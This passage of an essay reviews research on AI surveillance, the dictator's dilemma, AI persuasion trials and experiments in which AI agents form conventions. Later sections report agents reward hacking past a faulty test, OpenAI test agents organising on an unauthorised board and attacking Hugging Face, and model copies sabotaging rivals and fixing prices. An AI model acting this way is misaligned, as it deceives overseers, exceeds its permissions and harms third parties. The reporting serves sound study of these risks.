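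Police purchases of AI were not effectively random, as the weather was, so police who bought AI may have been making other changes at the same time. Beraja and colleagues checked for this in several ways. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no difference, which suggests that the result was not simply due to some governments being good at adopting technology. Controlling for police hiring also hardly changed the estimate. The result is still statistically fragile, since the main estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, though some other versions are more significant. Beraja and colleagues also explicitly reject the conclusion that AI was the main source of China's political stability.

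Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. The technology therefore replaced some officers who might have refused to confront a crowd, but it also created a need for analysts.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, separates the effects of cameras and facial recognition more clearly. The study used AI to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest, but only within about 200 metres. Some protests seem to have moved a short distance away, and cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests overall. Cities whose police had facial recognition did have fewer, especially where cameras were also dense. The proposed explanation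 is that people avoid spots with visible cameras, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a crowd forms. The city-level result is only a correlation, but it fits Beraja and colleagues' finding that cameras needed AI to be effective.

### Whether surveillance replaces trust

Cameras seem to prevent ordinary crime. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. They used the presence of local camera manufacturers to separate the effect of cameras from cities' reasons for installing them. Crime fell faster in cities with denser camera networks, particularly crime in public view. People in those cities also felt safer, were more satisfied with the government and worked longer hours.

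But surveillance seems to work best where people already trust one another or the state. University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals’ sense of safety* reports that cameras in China made local residents feel safer, but migrants only if they had strong social ties, especially with neighbours. Chen's *Does State Surveillance Benefit a Firm’s Internal Control?* found that firms got better at controlling their own staff and accounts in cities where the state had installed cameras, and improved more where people trusted institutions more. If cameras could replace trust, we would expect them to help most where trust was lowest.

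The effects may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, partly because they watch themselves and one another, but that people become less careful as they get used to it and learn how often rule-breakers are punished. A system that fined every offence at once might avoid this, because people would keep seeing that it worked.

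Surveillance can also provoke protest. In Poland, two analyses found that municipalities with more secret agents had fewer individual acts of resistance, such as refusing to work on Saturdays, but more group protests. The police may have sent agents where they expected trouble, so *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* examines how sensitive these results are to hidden differences between municipalities. If the results are right, a government that reduces individual resistance could still make collective resistance more likely.

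### The dictator's dilemma

A ruler who uses fear to make people obey also makes them afraid to say what they think, a problem political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. If 30 percent of the population opposes the ruler but only one opponent in ten dares to say so, a survey would show 3 percent opposition. If real opposition doubled to 60 percent, the survey would show 6 percent, which the ruler might easily dismiss even though most of the country had turned against the regime.

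Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested whether reminding people of surveillance makes them censor themselves. The study surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where security forces had killed hundreds of people during mass protests in January 2022. Respondents who read a reminder that the government could access information about their online activity were about 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions. The effect was 6.1 points among regular users of foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest. The reminder therefore mainly deterred those who knew most about politics, whose answers might have been especially useful to the government. Telling people that encryption protected their answers had no detectable effect, perhaps because they did not believe it.

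The difference of a few points may understate the effect of surveillance, because the experiment measured only how one extra reminder affected people who already lived under it. The reaction also occurs in democracies. According to *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately in June 2013, after news reports revealed the extent of the American government's internet monitoring.

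Self-censorship also degrades the data that a ruler could use to train AI. A censorship system learns from examples of forbidden posts what to delete. If people are too afraid to write such posts, the system has few examples, and those who still criticise the government use puns and code words. Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the authoritarian data problem. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding more data did not easily solve the problem.

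Two episodes in China show the difference between censoring something known and something new. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that the messaging service WeChat was soon blocking private jokes about Xi and immortality. In November 2022, protesters against strict covid rules held up blank sheets of paper. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that this signalled dissent without putting anything forbidden in writing. The government abandoned the rules within weeks. Censors can learn to recognise blank paper too, but a protest may already have spread by then.

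Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make the dilemma worse. A government that censors criticism and then trains AI on what remains will get advice that reflects its own ideology. If it acts on that advice and suppresses reports of the results, the next round of data will be no better. Democracies have biased data too, but elections and a free press give their leaders more chances to learn that something is wrong.

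This argument is about what could happen, and there is little direct evidence that it has. A co-author of the essay called its arguments "plausibility claims" in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), and welcomed Yang's research as a serious test of a very similar idea. Yang's experiment supports the claim that repression spoils training data, but it measured how well AI censors posts and did not test whether bad data leads rulers to make bad decisions.

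### Whether better sensing solves the dilemma

Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance solves the dictator's information problem by revealing which individuals oppose the regime. A ruler who doesn't know who they are has to keep everyone content, for instance with benefits for the whole population, but surveillance lets the ruler arrest a few people and spend less on the rest. Xu found that arrests of political activists and spending on public security both increased in Chinese counties after they acquired digital surveillance systems. The rise in arrests doesn't show how many of those arrested were a real threat.

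Xu and Yang may both be right, because they write about different kinds of information. Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a meeting even if everyone there lies about it, but a censorship system depends on what people choose to write. Better sensors would therefore help a ruler most with facts that people can't easily hide, such as where they go and what they buy. They would help less with questions such as whether a new tax would cause a revolt, which people may be unable to answer honestly even to themselves until it happens.

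Surveillance that people know about deters them but makes them less frank. A secret microphone could record honest opinions without deterring anyone, but only until the ruler acted on them. Once the police arrest somebody for a remark at the dinner table, the neighbours start being careful at dinner. *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, from the University of Georgia, adds that much of the power of AI surveillance comes from a "panopticon bluff", the false belief that the system sees everything. People who discover its gaps lose some of their fear.

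A ruler with perfect surveillance would no longer need to bluff about watching everyone, but would still not learn everything. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* presents a mathematical model in which people under perfect surveillance either defy the ruler openly or censor themselves completely. Their choice depends on how bold they are and no longer on how much dissent they would like to express. The ruler in this model could therefore identify every open opponent without knowing how discontented the silent people were.

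Yang found that data from free countries made censorship AI more accurate, because people there write openly about topics that are censored elsewhere. Law thinks the benefit is limited, since political discussion on Western platforms differs in language and style from the coded speech people use inside China. Human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. A singleton would also have no free countries left to supply new data. It could use old archives, but they would become less useful as language and grievances changed.

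More capable AI may weaken Yang's result. A system trained mainly on censored posts has little information for interpreting a new pun, but a large language model might work out its meaning from knowledge of the language, as a person would. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) reports that the Chinese Communist Party already uses such models to automate censorship. An AI could also learn a great deal from people who confided in it as an assistant, as long as they believed it would not report them. The dilemma would remain in some form because people would still have reasons to hide what they think, but hiding it might become much harder.

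### Trials of AI persuasion

A ruler who could change what people thought would have less reason to frighten them. Controlling information might also help a ruler stop opponents from acting together or get people to accept a new authority. Success at one of these would not guarantee success at the others. People can dislike a government but be unable to organise against it, and they can agree with its policies without thinking it has a right to rule.

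The largest trials have tested whether AI can change opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked in writing with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. Most of the models had instructions to argue for a particular position. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing people's final opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

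One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5. Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original change.

Bigger models were only modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add less than 5 if the trend continued. Training a model specifically to persuade could matter more. In one test, a second model chose what a small open model said by predicting which of at least 12 possible replies would be most convincing. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly that of a much larger commercial model. A ruler with the best AI might therefore have less of an advantage in persuasion than in other things.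 Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

Supplying a lot of information increased persuasion the most. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than only telling it to persuade, but it also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 percent of GPT-4o's factual claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent when it used other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since ordering a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. This suggests that models make more mistakes when they try to produce more claims.

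*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
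| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as they did, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of inaccurate claims the AI made was almost unrelated to whether the people talking to it thought it had made things up.

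In a follow-up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to maintain its effect on their opinions.

Most of these conversations also presented only one side. In an election, an opponent could use AI too. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025) tested short videos about a proposed public security law on people in China. Videos supporting the law cut the share willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, while critical videos raised it by 6.6. These figures imply shares of about 11 percent without videos, 7 percent after supportive ones and 18 percent after critical ones. In this case a government might have gained at least as much from blocking its critics' videos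 as from making its own.

### Biased advisers in ordinary use

Participants in most persuasion trials know what they will be discussing. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to do so while they were asking about other things, such as recipes or spreadsheets. Something similar happened in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

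*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler approach on 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to an AI assistant built for the study. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally, while others used the normal version. At the end, some of those with the normal version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

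The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by about 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about one.

One reason was that the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and never to 40 percent of participants, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't explain everything, though, because participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, and the effect on them was no larger. Passing remarks are probably also much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

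Users also rated the biased assistant as more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, but a company that tried harder to persuade users would presumably lose more customers.

These results are reassuring about one chatbot with hidden instructions on a single issue in a competitive market, but less so about an AI that everyone had to use. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their assistant restrained and did not train it to persuade. A sole supplier could argue more openly because its users would have no alternative, and it could continue for decades. It could also influence people without arguing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that if both sides in a dispute relied on the same few AI companies, those companies could affect the outcome by deciding which positions their models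 would defend.

The trial also did not test advice to officials. A minister who asks an AI which of three policies would work best is already seeking a recommendation, so the AI would not have to wait for a chance to give one. Biased advice to a few hundred officials might matter far more than remarks to millions of voters, but none of these trials measured its effect.

### Coordinated AI accounts

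A campaign could also use AI to operate many accounts that appear to belong to different people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to converse with the public. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* mentions reports of AI-generated newsreaders in Venezuela and of manipulation around elections in Bangladesh, Turkey, Brazil and Argentina. These reports show that people are trying such methods, but not that the methods changed anyone's opinion.

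A 2023 study of Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the accounts, with no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Those accounts mostly posted public messages. AI accounts could reply to each person individually, which the trials found more persuasive, but they would still have to get people to talk with them. Platforms can also require users to prove their identity, which would be a serious obstacle for an outside AI but a much smaller one for an AI that controlled the platform.

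A million false accounts might be more effective at changing what people believe about one another than at changing what they think of the government. Someone who sees nothing but praise for the government may still dislike it but conclude that hardly anyone agrees.

### Stopping opponents from acting together

Rulers can survive widespread dislike if their opponents never act at the same time. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained this in 1978 with a model of riots. Suppose 100 people would each join a protest once enough others had. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If the police arrest the second person beforehand, the first protests alone and everyone else stays home, although nobody has changed their mind about the government.

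Real crowds are less fragile, because there is usually more than one person at each level of boldness. But the model shows why identifying a few organisers could reduce protest much more than watching every street, as the Chinese studies suggest. It also explains why protests so often surprise rulers. If the police later release that one person, a protest of one can grow to 100 with no change in public opinion for a survey to detect.

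In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors allowed much criticism of the government but deleted posts that might lead to collective action. The same researchers later estimated that the government produced about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to distract people and praise the country, and seldom to argue with critics. An AI could delete and write such posts much more cheaply, and it would not have to persuade anyone that the government was right.

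The evidence that surveillance can hinder coordination is therefore more direct than anything in the persuasion trials, which studied people one at a time. But it comes mainly from one country, whose government already had a large police force and a ruling party with members in most neighbourhoods. Facial recognition helped these institutions find people, but officers still had to make the arrests. The studies don't show that surveillance could hinder coordination for a ruler without such an organisation, though robots might eventually substitute for one.

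Outside sources of information also limit this kind of control. People who can read foreign news or use an encrypted messaging service can learn that others share their views, and organise where the police can't see them. Attempts to counter such sources have had mixed results. In 2022 the Chinese platform Weibo began to display users' locations. According to *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025), this did not deter critics abroad, but made users from different regions more hostile to one another. Such hostility could make it harder for them to unite.

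### Accepting a new authority

None of these studies tested whether AI could get people to accept a new authority. The persuasion trials concerned policies that an existing government would carry out, not whether people would obey an unfamiliar ruler, take its money as payment, or bring their disputes to its courts. Ma and colleagues found that people in cities with more cameras were more satisfied with their government, but the government had been in power for more than sixty years.

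People may like surveillance less once they know what it is for. *Knowing Is Disturbing* describes an experiment in which 4,507 people in mainland China read about eight kinds of digital control. Learning how the state used them for repression upset participants and made them view these practices less favourably. A new ruler who relied on surveillance from the beginning might therefore get people to obey but lose their approval.

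An AI may need people's approval less than it needs them to expect one another to go along with it. If institutions depend on such expectations, changing private opinions is neither necessary nor sufficient. An AI could persuade 60 percent of a town that its currency was a good idea, and the currency would still fail if each shopkeeper expected the others to refuse it. The currency could also succeed despite most shopkeepers disliking it, if they all expected the others to accept it. To study this, researchers would have to expose a whole community to the same campaign and observe what people did together, instead of asking individuals separately to rate their views from 0 to 100.

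A new authority would have particular trouble with competing sources of information, because the old authority would still be telling people that its laws and money were valid, much as Boris Yeltsin did during the Soviet coup of 1991. An AI that controlled every screen and telephone might silence such a rival and tell each person that everyone else had accepted its rule. But people could check that claim against ordinary experience. A baker told that everyone was using the new currency would find out the next morning whether the miller would take it.

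## Experiments and incidents in which AI agents form their own rules

If the baker and the miller were AI agents (language models that act by themselves over many steps), researchers could put a town of them together and see whether they started using a common currency. Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with rules much simpler than money. The results are relevant to whether AI could create institutions from nothing, and whether a ruler with AI staff would avoid the quarrels and free-riding of human staff.

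Early simulations gave little reason to expect either. In GovSim, built by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in 2024, agents share a limited resource and can ruin it by taking too much. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario. In Project Sid, also from 2024, the company Altera ran up to about a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took up different jobs and voted to change a tax. But the researchers had supplied the tax and the procedure for voting on it.

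### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents would agree on something that nobody had chosen for them. The agents were 24 copies of one model, and they played the naming game. In each round, two agents picked at random each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five rounds, and the prompt never mentioned that it belonged to a group.

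With each of the four models tested, the whole group ended up using a single letter. With three of the models, this happened within about 15 rounds of play across the group. Groups of up to 200 agents took about as long as small ones.

Some letters won far more often than others, even when single agents had no preference between them. In one test with only the letters Q and M, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first round, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Testing each agent separately before they interacted would therefore have revealed nothing unusual. By the third round they chose M 56.3 percent of the time. The difference came from how the model reacted to mixed experiences. An agent that had played M and met Q, and then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. When those two rounds came in the opposite order, it chose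 Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Small asymmetries like this grew as agents met others that had already shifted toward M.

Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent was enough. The share needed among the models ranged from 2 percent (one agent in 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and which letter the group started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that began in agreement on the weaker letter abandoned it without outside pressure.

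The winning letter is an institution in Hindriks and Guala's sense, since an agent that changed letters alone would lose 50 points instead of gaining 100. It also fits North's definition, which includes informal conventions. Searle would probably not count it as an institution, any more than a crew rowing in time, because an agent that says a different letter breaks no obligation to anyone.

However, agreeing on a letter is one of the easiest coordination problems, because every agent gains equally whichever letter wins and the experimenters supplied the points. A rule about property or taxes makes some people richer than others, so the losers have a reason to resist it. A ruler who supplied the model behind everyone's agents might be able to predict or plant the conventions they settled on, but the results on committed minorities suggest that a rival could plant agents to overturn them.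 A currency would be unreliable if one dissenter in 48 could overturn it.

### Paying to punish

Free-riding is a harder test, because each agent does better by breaking the rule while the others keep it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so an agent that contributes c tokens to a group of N members earns

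(20 − c) + 1.6C/N,

where C is the group's total contribution. With seven members, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes. If all seven contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens. If one keeps its 20 tokens while the other six contribute theirs, it earns 47.4 and they earn 27.4.

Before each round, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens a round, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing one another. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one. A punishment cost one token and took three from its target. If each of the six contributors spent one token punishing the free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18 tokens and end up worse off than if it had contributed. But each contributor would keep more tokens by leaving the punishment to the others.

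Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared the models with people who had played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by the economist Özgür Gürerk and others.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
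| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did, but hardly ever punished anyone. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly contributed less. One o1-mini agent wrote that it would earn most by contributing nothing, since nobody in its group could punish it. The comparison doesn't establish that reasoning caused the lower contributions, because the reasoning models all came from OpenAI and two completed only one run each. All of these models are also old now.

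The models that cooperated probably did not do so because of the sanctions. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, and GPT-4o agents almost never used punishment. These models may have been inclined to contribute under any rules. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which ran a public-goods game with and without punishment, supports this suspicion. The option to punish raises people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it did not raise the agents' contributions, whatever the size of the model. Agents that contributed more even tended to receive more punishment.

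The agents therefore joined an institution in North's sense, with formal rules and a means of enforcing them, but the researchers had designed it and the agents barely used it. Llama's cooperation was not an equilibrium, because each agent would have earned more by contributing less and nobody was punishing those who did. A ruler who employed such agents would save money on policing as long as they stayed generous, but would have to check whether their replacements were generous too each time it switched to a new model.

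### How a forbidden practice became normal

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that AI agents, much like office workers, learn what is really allowed by watching what their peers get away with. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with plans fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests used to check their code was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

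When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammates' work. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

In later rounds, the agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A single example raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, so the company's other models may behave differently.

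An accepted cheat might spread because it seems permitted or because it contains working code. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Permission clearly affected copying, but so did learning a method that worked.

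Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Cheating among the rest rose from 11 percent just after the first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12 percent cheated after three rounds instead of 30 percent. In small teams, warnings worked well against an unlabelled cheat but poorly against one already recorded as accepted, which 82 percent still used.

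This resembles the highway where the posted limit is 65 and everyone drives at 75. The written rule prohibited cheating, but the automatic check let it through, so the working rule permitted it. In North's terms, weak enforcement changed the effective rule. The case fits Hindriks and Guala's account less well, because an agent could pass by cheating whether or not the others did. The agents were learning from one another more than adjusting to one another. The label "accepted" is closer to one of Searle's status functions, since identical code led to different behaviour depending on what it counted as. But the grading software assigned this status, and the agents took it as given.

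It is also unclear whether the agents had anything like a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) warns that researchers often build human mechanisms for following norms into their agents, or test for those mechanisms, even though language models may work through unknown ones. A model can imitate nearby text without treating it as a standard that others ought to meet.

The habit did not last well either. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the previous one, the rate was 39 percent. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. This is encouraging for Finnveden and colleagues' proposal to reset AI staff after each task. Human customs survive because people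 remember them and teach them to newcomers, so an owner who erases AI agents' memory can erase much of a custom they have formed.

### An organisation nobody planned

In Vaid's experiments the researcher decided who could see whose work, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI decided this for themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents taking a cybersecurity test had shared an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

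According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents organised themselves into a hierarchy with its own management rules. When the agent that started the board was running low on computing power, it handed its work to a successor, which then assigned jobs to the others. About 700 agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents risked their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that might help the rest. When one agent proposed contacting a real person, another vetoed the idea, and the first dropped it. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

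This is the clearest known case of AI agents creating an organisation that nobody had designed, but it is less clear whether the organisation was an institution. The agents had rules and some agents obeyed them, which is roughly what North requires, though a single veto is weak evidence of enforcement. Each agent also had reason to cooperate if it expected the others to share what they found, as Hindriks and Guala's account would predict. The leader's position passed from one agent to another, as an office does. But the others may have followed the new leader because it had more information and computing power, without regarding it as entitled to command them, so the case doesn't satisfy Searle's account.

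The agents' restraint was also inconsistent. They objected to writing to a stranger while hundreds of them were attacking a company. *Governance by Design* (2026) argues that agents often caution one another without being told to, but that these norms are unreliable unless someone turns them into formal procedures. The evidence from the incident is also incomplete. Axios reports that the outside investigators saw only a small part of it and relied on AI to read the records, and the AI sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

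The incident suggests that agents with a common goal can divide up work and accept direction without pay, promotion or threats, which human organisations seldom manage. That would help an AI trying to rule as a singleton. But these agents organised against the wishes of the company that ran them, so the AI would have to worry that its subordinates might also organise without it.

### Whether copies of one model work together

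Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that whether copies of one model cooperate depends on their instructions. In one experiment, three copies had to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, and none had any information about the others. The copies soon concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of accounts and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's work.

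A ruler who gave two departments incompatible tasks, such as raising as much tax as possible and keeping every farm in business, would face this problem even if neither department had private interests. Newer models handled the conflict better. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 trials ended in a truce, while most trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. More capable models could also win by force sooner, and some locked out their rivals before making peace.

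In several of the trials with Mythos 5, the copies agreed to hold a tournament to decide which language made the program run fastest. The losers then gave up their own tasks and let the winner take over. Nobody had told them to do this, and each loser would have served its own instructions better by continuing to fight after the results were in. Of all these cases, this comes closest to Searle's account, because the losers behaved as if the result gave the winner a right to the program. By keeping their agreement with one another, the losers also disobeyed the people who had given them their tasks. However, the agent working in Rust privately looked for a test that it would probably win but that would seem neutral to the others.

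Another problem is that copies with the same instructions tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents started work on a computer game together, 18 of them gave their first version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to share a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Each requested a place many times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best jointly by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other, the copies all started betraying each other at the same moment. An agent that realised the others would do whatever it did would have cooperated. The similarity that causes these failures also makes voting among copies a weak safeguard.

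Similarity also helped copies coordinate against their customers. Anthropic put three to eight agents in charge of rival shops with identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, a set of rules that no one had designed. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a remedy that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues proposed. Separate software, which would again be an institution designed by people, watches the market for collusion and raises the penalties step by step.

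Copies do not automatically pool what they know, either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of people make the same mistake, because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows.

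This result bears on dispersed knowledge, because if four copies cannot combine a handful of facts in conversation, a million copies in a million villages would hardly do better. A ruler would get more from sending all the facts to one agent, provided that someone could write them down, which Hayek doubted, and that one agent could read them all, which Simon doubted. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that discussion among copies may improve quickly, but even groups of Mythos 5 copies did worse than a single well-informed agent.

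Evidence is mixed on whether many agents achieve more than one. Anthropic let 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. The group of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. About half of the group's flaws were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. The agents in the group invented their own tools and specialities, but the task barely required them to rely on one another.

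When agents built a game together, older models kept making changes that clashed with one another's work, and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mostly by leaving one another's files alone, and only Sonnet 5 both shared files and finished most of its changes. Putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. Agents exchange messages faster than people and don't bargain over salaries, but that doesn't mean they generally coordinate better, because a small human team can agree on who does what without several members starting the same job.

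### Why these rules do not yet bind people

The agents in these experiments could not leave. In the naming game, they could not switch to a game with better payoffs, and the researchers could stop it at any time. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that agents form a society only under rules that a host platform imposes, including a way to settle disputes, and that agents scattered across the open internet do not form one, however often they interact. The agents at OpenAI are a partial counterexample because they made their own meeting place and rules, but they depended on OpenAI's computers, and the company could shut them down.

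People, by contrast, have no reason to follow a convention among AI agents unless breaking it costs them something. None of the agents described here had property that people recognised, courts that people used or police who could make arrests.

AI agents can make agreements that people keep if an existing institution backs those agreements. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees over a week and closed 186 deals. The goods changed hands because the employees had agreed to take part. Employees represented by stronger models got better results, and those represented by weaker models did not notice their disadvantage. The agents needed no authority of their own to affect who got what.

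Rules among AIs can also affect people who never accepted them. Customers of the colluding shops would pay the higher price without knowing that the sellers had a rule. The attack on Hugging Face could do damage whether or not the company recognised the hierarchy on the message board. In both cases the AIs bypassed human institutions, but those institutions could still respond. Competition authorities can fine the owners of shops that fix prices, and California sued OpenAI over the July incident.

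This could change if people came to depend on markets where most of the traders were agents. Anthropic thinks dealings between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those that involve people. Suppose the agents that bought and sold most of the world's flour settled on electricity credits as payment, for no better reason than a group of Llama agents had for settling on M. The baker would then have to accept credits to stay in business, even if no law required it and no AI had planned it. Researchers have not yet run the naming game with people and agents in the same group, so nobody knows what share of the group would have to be agents to change what people do.

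## Case evidence on governments and AI companies

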